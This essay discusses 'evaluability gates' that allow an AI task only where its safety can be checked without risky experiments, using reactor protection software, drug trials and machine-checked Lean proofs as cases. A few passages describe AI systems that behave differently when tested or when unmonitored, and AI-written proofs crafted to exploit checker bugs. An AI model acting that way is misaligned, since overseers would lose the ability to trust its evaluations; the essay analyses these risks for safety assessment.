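# Evaluability as a gate on which tasks AI should be allowed to perform

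## What the rule says and what counts as a safe check

An evaluability gate allows an AI system to do a task only if people can check its safety on that task without running an experiment that could itself do serious harm. The gate requires "evaluability", a term Srivastava and Sah (2026) use in *The AI Evaluability Gap* for a system's capacity to generate and keep renewing enough evidence for confident decisions about it.

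Most technology doesn't need such a rule because developers can test it first, when a failure does far less harm than it would later. Carmakers crash prototypes with dummies in the seats, and software firms try new releases on spare machines. But for some of the work that companies might give an AI system, no trial short of real use would settle whether it is safe. Lu also points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) that AI can harm outsiders while it is still being evaluated, even in a simulation, if the system can find a way out.

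### The task, the harm and the evidence

Anyone applying the gate must first specify the task, the harm to rule out, and the evidence they can safely collect. Suppose a city wants an AI system to time the traffic lights at a busy junction. The task is timing the lights at that particular junction with its particular equipment, and the harm is collisions. The city can safely replay recorded traffic through the system, run it in a simulator, and let it compute timings alongside the old controller without controlling the lights. The system may take over if this evidence gives the city enough confidence that it won't cause collisions, but the city may not make up for weak evidence by testing the system on live traffic.

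Srivastava and Sah have a formula for "enough confidence". An organisation should take an action D if and only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

where E is the available evidence, Conf is a number between 0 and 1 for how well E warrants the action, and τ is a threshold that rises with the stakes. They want Conf to be calibrated, so that decisions labelled 95% confident turn out right about 95% of the time, and they want the organisation to name τ beforehand. The gate adds a restriction on E. Write T for the task, H for the harm, and E_safe for the evidence that people can get without risking serious or irreversible harm. Then the rule is to allow T if and only if

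Conf(allow T | E_safe) > τ(H).

A task can fail this condition without being dangerous. The traffic system may be excellent, but the city may have no acceptable way to find out. When confidence is too low, Srivastava and Sah advise an organisation to gather more evidence, postpone the decision or add other controls to compensate. A pass is also temporary, because users change their habits and developers retrain their models. In this framework, confidence without fresh evidence gradually moves back towards the level it would have with no evidence at all.

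The harm also needs a baseline, because collisions happen under the old controller too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a precise way to set one for a system that answers questions. The designers choose a harmful event and a threshold. A question counts as dangerous if releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, raises the risk of that event by more than the threshold. This excludes background risk, so the city should count only the collisions that the new timing would add at the junction.

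Few authors defend the gate in this pure form. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that, strictly speaking, an AI has to be safe but nobody has to verify that it is. He also calls going ahead without justified confidence a "cross-your-fingers" strategy and finds it scary. In practice, fields from reactor software to medical trials use versions of the rule, most of them looser.

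Any version of the rule is hard to apply partly because "is it safe?" can mean three things. Suppose a company has an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, write a script to move customer records into a new database. The question could be whether the output is good, which here means that the script copies the records correctly. It could be whether the system was safe while producing the output, or whether the agent used machines it had no permission to use. It could also be whether the output is used safely, which it may not be if staff run the script on the only copy of the data. The answers can differ, since an agent can steal a password and still write a flawless script, and a faulty script does no damage if staff run it on a spare copy.

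Carlsmith writes in his notes that the difference matters because developers can usually notice when an AI merely does a job badly, adjust and try again, which they could not do after losing control of it. He makes one exception for jobs that produce a safety measure, where a flaw in the output can lead to disaster even if the AI meant no harm.

### Direct evidence and safe evidence

Collecting more safe evidence often fails to give a clear answer, as Charlie Griffin (2026) explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Feedback on a task is direct when it comes from the outcome one cares about, and in many cases people have to trade directness against safety. His example is a new drug. Giving it to a patient provides the most direct evidence, but if the drug fails, the patient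 may already be dead. Testing it on cells in a petri dish endangers nobody, but the cells are a proxy, a measurable stand-in, and their response may not match the body's.

This has happened in medicine. In 2006 the company TeGenero first tested TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, on people. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the antibody had passed tests on human cells, and that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. Six healthy volunteers in London then received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated. All six began to react within minutes and ended up in intensive care with several organs failing. *Living in LALA land?*, a later history of such antibodies, reports that some suffered permanent injury.

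Researchers explain the failure differently, but they agree that monkeys were a worse stand-in for humans than anyone had thought. TeGenero had assumed the antibody's target was identical in the two species. Some researchers later reported differences of up to 4% in the stretch where the antibody binds, and others pointed to differences in how the two species' cells express the target. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the relevant condition from medical statistics to AI. Under that condition, a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population at issue. Collecting more monkey data would not have made it predict the outcome in humans.

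The trial also shows that the trade-off is not fixed. The investigators did not leave a proper interval between volunteers, and they dosed the sixth man after the first had begun to show symptoms. If they had waited, the evidence would have been just as direct and fewer people would have been harmed. But someone has to take the first dose of a new drug, and a rule for medicine as strict as the pure gate would forbid that dose for many drugs. That is a fair reason to hesitate over the pure gate elsewhere.

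Stopping early does not always help either. Attarwala describes a second drug, the hepatitis B treatment fialuridine. Animals had shown no toxic reaction at a hundred times the human dose, and investigators at first found no liver damage in a pilot study of 43 patients that lasted two or four weeks. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly fell ill. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. A check is therefore safe only if people can halt it and can also either undo its effects or know that the damage will stay small.

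European law has a version of this requirement for AI. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets companies test certain high-risk systems under real-world conditions, outside the supervised settings known as sandboxes, if they follow a testing plan and meet other conditions. One of these, point (k) in the copy of *Article 60* published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A wrong loan recommendation easily meets this condition, but a wrong dose does not once a patient has swallowed it. A 2026 amendment, the EU AI Act's *Article 60a*, allows member states to open such testing to further groups of regulated products.

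A good deal depends on whether a task has intermediate steps between a harmless test, such as one in a petri dish, and the real outcome, such as the effect on a patient. Griffin imagines training an AI to make money. Its developers could reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, then for raising the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each step is more direct and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually, and a careless company could survive several mistakes even at the last step. Other tasks have little between a harmless proxy and an irreversible outcome. Griffin fears that research on keeping very advanced AI safe is one of them.

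### Checking the output and checking the process

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses a string theory textbook to illustrate two broad ways of deciding whether to trust a piece of work. An output check examines the work itself, for example by reading the book and trying to follow its claims. A process check examines what produced the work, such as the reputation of the professors who wrote the book and the peer review it went through. For an AI system, a process check might draw on its training, internal workings or record on similar tasks.

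Pure output checks are rare. Multiplication allows one, since anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97, whether the numbers came from a schoolchild or a machine cleverer than every human. Most output checks also depend on assumptions about how the output was produced. A detective believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent so much consistent detail. A manager's code review may catch every honest mistake but miss a bug that the programmer took care to hide, so the review is only as reliable as the manager's grounds for thinking the programmer honest. In earlier notes, Carlsmith extends the point to a solar cell. The usual tests are convincing when an ordinary company built the cell, but would be less convincing if the builder were a superintelligent system that wanted to fool the testers. A second opinion helps only if it is independent, so an auditor paid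 by the solar company would not count.

Process checks have to use work that people can judge to assess work that they can't. Suppose examiners can mark physics problems at the first and second levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train an AI on the first level, test it on the second, and treat the result as evidence about the third. This inference fails if the AI can tell which answers the examiners can mark and behaves differently on the rest.

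When a harm would be unrecoverable, the gate can't rely on the most direct output check, which is waiting to see whether the harm happens. Trust has to rest on a forecast from other evidence. Carlsmith counts every such forecast as process-focused in a limited sense, because nobody can inspect the future.

### Hard to check and unsafe to check

How much an output check can establish depends on the kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, taken from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as adding up a shopping bill or proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria. Saying whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes an answer right, even though people can easily judge the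 answers.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Choosing an employee based on a short interview is probably an everyday example, because interviewers may repeatedly fall for smooth talkers, and a second interviewer with the same weakness will not correct the first. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from research. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that they thought carried light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

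Scalable oversight refers to methods, many of them using AI, that help people judge work they could not reliably judge alone. Reviewers might split a large question into pieces small enough to check, or listen to two AI systems argue about it. How difficult a task these methods can handle is an open question. Carlsmith doubts that a big team of average online gig workers could assess new work in string theory, however finely it was divided.

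None of this makes a task unsafe to check. Griffin's example is a document setting out a company's culture. Even an experienced manager may be unable to tell from reading it whether it is any good. But the company can adopt it, watch what happens to profits, and drop it if things go badly. The results may be slow and noisy, and the company gets few chances to repeat the experiment, but it can recover from a bad document. The result of the first dose of TGN1412 was easy to judge, but getting it put six men in intensive care. The culture document would pass the gate, while an equally strict rule would block the first dose.

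The literature does not always distinguish work that is hard to assess from work that is dangerous to try out. Griffin suggests that a lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues define fuzziness by missing criteria and treat missing feedback as a further problem. Their usage is more helpful here because the two problems have different remedies. Better judges and scalable oversight help with the first, and smaller trials, containment and reversible steps help with the second.

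The problems do overlap when a direct trial is ruled out, because people then have to infer from proxies how the real thing would go, and that inference is often hard to supervise. Experiments could correct the physicists who believed in the aether, and their error did little harm in the meantime. But someone who misreads the proxies for an irreversible harm may discover the mistake only when the harm occurs.

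### Gates on tasks, systems and autonomy

A gate can also apply to a whole system instead of a task. A regulator might approve or forbid the system whatever people mean to use it for, as in the proposal to ban long-term planning agents that nobody can safely test. Such a gate is simple to administer but blunt. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same accuracy, 94%. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records every case in which a clinician overrules it, and watches for drift. At the other, clinicians use it when they choose, and the accuracy figure is the only evidence. Only the first hospital can defend its decision with confidence, so a single verdict on the model would be wrong for one of them. The randomised rollout was an experiment on patients, though, and under the gate it would count as safe evidence only if clinicians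 could catch the model's errors in time.

Other proposals limit how much a system may do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes certificates issued by an outside body that would cap an agent's autonomy for a given model, tools and working environment. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what an organisation authorises it to do, and divides the authorisation into five levels.

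*Soei* (2026), a framework for AI agents that write software, requires evidence for each level of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only proposes code, and a person applies every change. At the highest level, it merges and deploys code unattended within a set policy, and the evidence must include a signed record of where each piece of work came from and a log that auditors can replay. Agents earn a level separately for each class of task and lose it automatically if their results get worse, for instance after an upgrade to the underlying model.

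Limits on autonomy change what counts as a safe check. If a person applies every change, a bad proposal has no effect until someone has looked at it, so the agent can be tested on its real work. A task that would fail the gate at full autonomy may pass when a person reviews each change. This review takes time, and it protects only as well as the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Reviewers may not do that well on tasks that are hard to supervise.

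## Reactor protection software: a limit on what testing can support

A human reviewer is little help when a nuclear reactor has to shut down quickly. The reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure, and stops the reactor when they become dangerous. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for critical protection that normally needs no human help for about the first 30 minutes after a fault. Whoever approves such a system therefore has to trust it in advance. Engineers can test it safely by feeding it simulated readings with no reactor attached. Since the 1980s, British regulators have had to decide how much confidence those tests can support.

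### Sizewell B

In June 1989 the MP Malcolm Bruce asked the government about relying solely on computers to protect Sizewell B, a Suffolk reactor that was not yet running. The minister Michael Spicer replied that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). Only the computer-based system would protect against the rarest faults, but it would seldom have to act on them.

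In October 1991 another minister, David Heathcoat-Amory, told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe. According to Hansard, the inspectorate wanted a demonstration that the company had produced the software to an excellent standard, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype through to production.

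ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, describes the reliability required of the two systems. Together they had to fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands, where a demand is an occasion when the protection has to act. The primary system typically contributed 1 in 1,000 and the secondary system 1 in 10,000. These figures multiply to 1 in 10 million only if the two systems fail independently, and the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. Sizewell B, the country's only pressurised water reactor, is still operating, according to the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, but one reactor's history could never confirm a failure rate that low.

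### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, it will get through 30,000 tests only about 5% of the time. An engineer who sees 30,000 tests and no failure can therefore be 95% confident that p is no higher than 1 in 10,000. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

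3/n

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. More confidence takes more tests. ONR quotes about 46,000 tests for 99% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 7,000 for 50%. Showing Sizewell B's joint target of 1 in 10 million by testing alone would take 30 million.

The same rule works for systems that run continuously, with hours of operation in place of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would take about 340 years. The requirement is still reasonable, because a system that only just met it would have about a one in ten chance of causing at least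 one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask a more direct question: how long is the system likely to keep working? They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

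t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. It must run for a billion hours without a failure before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more.

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the software needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who can test for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. That person essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

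Real programs also fail during testing, and developers then repair them. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns from this process in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults are harder to find because they rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

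### Tests have to resemble use

These figures mean little if the tests differ from real demands. ONR wants engineers to select tests at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs, and to start every test with the system in the same state. Suppose they overlook a kind of demand that makes up 1 in 1,000 real demands, and the software fails on it every time. They could run 30 million tests without seeing a failure and conclude that the failure rate was below 1 in 10 million, when it was really 1 in 1,000. Running more of the same tests would increase their confidence in the wrong figure without correcting it.

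Bridge engineers can avoid this limit by testing with extra weight, since a bridge that holds twice its intended load will very probably hold the ordinary one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of events, which may look ordinary. A program can handle two similar inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them. So a program that has been reliable at one site may not be reliable at another, where users will give it different inputs.

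Cheap computing has since made it possible to simulate very large numbers of demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but point out that engineers now have to trust the test harness, which feeds the system its inputs, and the oracle, which checks whether each response was right. An AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, though there is no reason to expect this of ordinary protection software.

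### What other evidence adds

Regulators don't approve a reactor on test results alone. A developer can also cite a good record on earlier projects, backup copies of the software, or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini examined these other kinds of evidence and found that each falls well short of showing that software meets the strictest requirements.

If a developer's method has succeeded on all n earlier projects and the observer started with no opinion, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product will not meet its requirements. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones and that someone knows the old products met their requirements.

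Experiments found that combining two versions of a program written by separate teams improves reliability, but by far less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so the second version is more likely to fail where the first did. If each version fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail together on 1 in a million. If the second version instead fails on a tenth of the demands where the first fails, both will fail together on 1 in 10,000. Proofs have a different weakness, because they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

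Combining a good record with a long test without failures raises confidence somewhat, because the record gives the observer a better starting opinion and the test strengthens it. But a record of a few projects justifies only a modest starting opinion, so the final confidence isn't dramatically higher. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no method existed for validating complex software to the strictest levels. Developers might build a system that meets those levels, but they wouldn't know that until it had been in use for a very long time.

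Civil aviation responded by certifying software mainly on good development practice, without asking for a demonstrated failure rate. Defenders of that approach can point out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini disagree with some people who had used their argument to defend the approach, saying that regulators are right not to ask for a failure rate nobody can demonstrate. They reply that following good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable system, and that the industry had gathered little hard evidence on how much each practice helps. They think regulators who want to let a system operate on weaker evidence should openly set a less strict requirement and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

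Later work asks what happens when a confident safety claim is simply wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a simple calculation with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have no more than 1 accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% turn out to have 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of up to

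0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the certifiers were wrong, so improving the claimed figure from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion would make practically no difference. Strigini offers two remedies. Confidence can grow as the aircraft flies without surprises, although the first passengers bear the risk in the meantime. The certifiers can also establish a weaker claim that holds even if the main one fails. If they could be sure that the bad models had no more than 1 accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

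### The cap and the second system

The nuclear regulator instead made sure that no piece of software needs to be that reliable. A 1991 draft guide, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, said that no one should claim a rate below 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for safety-critical software. ONR keeps that limit in its December 2023 guide, which is due for review in December 2026. It considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, but leaves open that better software engineering could one day justify a lower one.

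Even that claim needs a robust justification. Without one, the operator should claim only that the system fails on no more than about three demands in ten. To claim a lower failure rate, it needs both production excellence, ONR's term for high standards from the first specification to the commissioned system, and checks by people independent of the supplier. Assessing production excellence is largely a check of process, while the independent team examines both the finished software and how the supplier made it. If that team finds many faults, the operator must correct them and also go back through the production process to look for similar errors, because the faults are evidence about how the supplier worked. ONR also suggests testing a reactor safety system of the highest class on site for around 12 months before commissioning with radioactive material begins, so that the system can respond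 to real plant signals while a mistake can't yet release any radioactivity.

Where a reactor needs a probability of failure lower than 1 in 10,000, ONR currently expects a simple hardware system as the second line of defence. Despite considerable research, it is still unclear whether two complex computer systems can be independent enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. ONR may accept such a pair as a special case, after an analysis of everything that could make both fail together. The draft principles of 2026 give no figure in their section on programmable safety systems, but they recommend the same remedy of using different kinds of systems and requiring less reliability from each when nobody can demonstrate the reliability of one system. They also call for at least two diverse and independent ways to shut down a civil reactor.

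The second system lowers the reliability that testing has to show for the computer. Testing could not have shown that Sizewell B's computer would fail on only 1 in 10 million demands, but about 3,000 failure-free tests could have shown, with 95% confidence, that it would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000. A task that fails the gate on its own may therefore pass if a simpler system catches the failures. This only works if the simpler system is independent, which is why ONR cares so much about how it is built.

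### What the cap gives up

The cap limits the reliability an operator may claim for the software, but doesn't stop the operator from installing it. If Sizewell B's computer is better than 1 in 1,000, the reactor still gets the benefit. This partly answers the objection that a cap loses the benefit of software that may be much better than anyone can prove.

The second system does have drawbacks. Someone has to pay for it and maintain it, and a protection system that acts when nothing is wrong can start a chain of faults. These drawbacks matter to a government that, in the words of a UK government policy paper, wants safety standards "applied proportionately, including in relation to cost". Operators might also turn down useful software because they could claim so little reliability for it.

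The objection is stronger where the present arrangement is poor, but the evidence is also easiest to get there. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. If surgeons failed at some procedure once in 100 operations, about 300 robotic operations without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the robot was no worse. Those operations would be safe checks only if a surgeon could step in before a mistake did serious harm. A strict rule gives up gains only where the existing system is already excellent and the new one may be better still, because no feasible test can then show which is safer.

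The weakest part of the rule is probably its use of a single number. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that people kept crediting them with fixed limits such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had meant to show how much evidence a given claim needs, and they called it absurd to apply the same limits to every system. A nuclear protection system could in principle consist of a few lines of code without an operating system, whereas air traffic control depends on vast networks of software. A single cap is easy to enforce, but it may be too strict for the first and will often be too generous for the second. Even so, the requirements for protection systems have become stricter. The system proposed for the UK version of the EPR, a newer reactor design, had to achieve 10⁻⁹ failures per demand, a hundred times stricter than at Sizewell B. If a computer were credited with reliability only up to the cap,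 other independent systems would have to supply the remaining factor of 10⁻⁵.

### AI in nuclear plants

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which is not a formal regulatory position, describes a project in which regulators and companies worked through possible uses of AI together. It reports that researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It adds that AI can succeed in many nuclear applications alongside other technology, and that ONR now sees signs that some systems containing AI could be shown to be safe if their overall design is suitable. ONR advises operators to start with stricter controls where the AI's reliability is very uncertain, and to relax them as they gain experience.

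Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, sorts uses of AI partly by how well the rest of the plant can contain a failure. In one example, which closely resembles Sizewell B, an AI system may shut down a plant, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. False alarms would still cause outages, so the AI has to be reasonably reliable, but safety wouldn't depend on it alone. Adelard warns that it may be very hard to estimate how often an AI system will fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that this rate may change when developers retrain it.

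In ONR's project, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station looked at AI that would sort radiographs of welds into cleared and defective ones. A qualified radiographer would review every weld the AI flagged but would check the cleared ones only periodically, so a defect the AI missed could get through. By the 3/n rule, to show with 95% confidence that the AI misses no more than 1 defect in 1,000, the companies would have to test it on about 3,000 defective welds and see it catch them all. Good manufacturers produce few such welds. ONR suggests that developers who lack examples for training consider data from other applications or synthetic data. If they also used such data for testing, the result would be reliable only to the extent that the data resembled real defects.

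## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics and software

Engineers can test a reactor's software on only some of the inputs it might meet, so testing supports a limited claim. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and a computer can check the proof without relying on whoever wrote it. This makes proving theorems the easiest case for the gate. The computer runs an output check, and doing so on an isolated machine endangers nobody. People still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted and decide what to do with it.

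### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. In slides about one such program, Lean, its creator Leonardo de Moura uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The author begins with a definition. A number n is odd if there is some whole number k for which

n = 2k + 1

Lean then displays the assumption (n is odd) and the goal (n × n is odd), and the author applies moves, or "tactics", until no goal remains. To reach this goal, the author has to supply a number m for which n × n = 2m + 1. Suppose the author offers m = 2k² + 2k. Lean confirms by algebra that

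(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

and the proof is complete. If the author had offered m = 2k² + k, the two sides would have differed by 2k and Lean would have rejected the proof. It makes no difference whether the author found m by algebra, by luck or by asking a chatbot.

Lean does this in two stages. A large part of the program, the elaborator, turns what the author writes into a proof term, a record of every step and the rule that justifies it. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks the record and accepts the theorem only if each step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions and theorems it has already accepted. Authors can skip a step while they work by typing "sorry", but the gap appears in the list of assumptions that Lean can print for any theorem.

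Only the kernel has to be reliable, because it checks whatever the elaborator, the tactics and the AI that chose them produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a model that produces nonsense just has to try again. Readers don't have to follow the proof, but they do have to understand the statement of the theorem and trust the kernel and a few axioms. Multiplication can be checked from its output alone, and few other kinds of work come as close to that as machine-checked proofs do.

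The check needs some precautions. Lean is also a programming language, so a file that contains a proof may also contain code that runs on the reader's computer. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the reader or compromise the system, and counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that compares the theorem with a separate copy of the intended statement and runs independent checkers in a sandbox.

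### When the kernel has a bug

Even a small kernel can contain errors. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, and nobody has found an exception. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

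The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's latest version no longer had. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) treats this as evidence against relying on a second checker. Paulson, who helped develop the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the kernel had missed.

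De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers him. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI to search the Lean kernel for more bugs, and nanoda caught every one that turned up. So a second kernel helps, but its failures may not be independent of the first's. An author who can test a false proof against both kernels can look for a combination of bugs that lets it pass both, as the Collatz file did.

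Lean's developers have since used proof to strengthen the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel called con-leche, which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain errors, so the developers added con-ron, a version in another programming language. The same error is very unlikely to exist in both languages' software.

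Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, considers the threat from devious AI authors theoretical so far. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Treating every AI author as malicious is still sensible, because the extra checks require little more than computing time.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest public trial of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night.

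The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for certifying it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same exported proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the exported proof, which was only data and so could not run hidden instructions.

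It helped that the statement came before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit what they were able to prove.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind it. By 26 November he had also confirmed a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines.

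None of this required anyone to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, or to understand the proof. Understanding it is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why in their usual terms. Many of them will find that unsatisfying, but the gate requires only confidence in the result.

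### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and these were much harder to assess. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, about 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had any Lean code. Lean's kernel would catch this kind of error, which a tired referee can overlook.

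A theorem with Lean code has not necessarily been checked, though. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on many of the other files, although Xena had no reason to expect them to fail.

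A reader can also be misled about which argument the computer has checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version and finds that the two do not correspond. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can depart from the original argument wherever that helps the file to compile, so the theorem may be true and the Lean proof valid even if the written proof contains a mistake. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The mismatch matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the written proof, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the formal statement instead.

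Reading the statement may be difficult too. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This kind of error does no lasting damage because nobody can prove a false statement. An error that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. If a slip in the definitions restricted the theorem to numbers that are both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be vacuously true because no such numbers exist, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

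Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, many theorems rest on definitions that experts have not already examined. The company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Xena argues that the proof's existence is the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because most mistakes would have made the theorem false. This is decent evidence, but it is weakest against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

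The gate might still have allowed OpenAI's AI to write the 722 papers, because a wrong paper does little harm if its publisher can withdraw it before anyone relies on it. The stakes are higher when a result goes into something people use, as it does when the theorem is about software.

### What the software proofs establish

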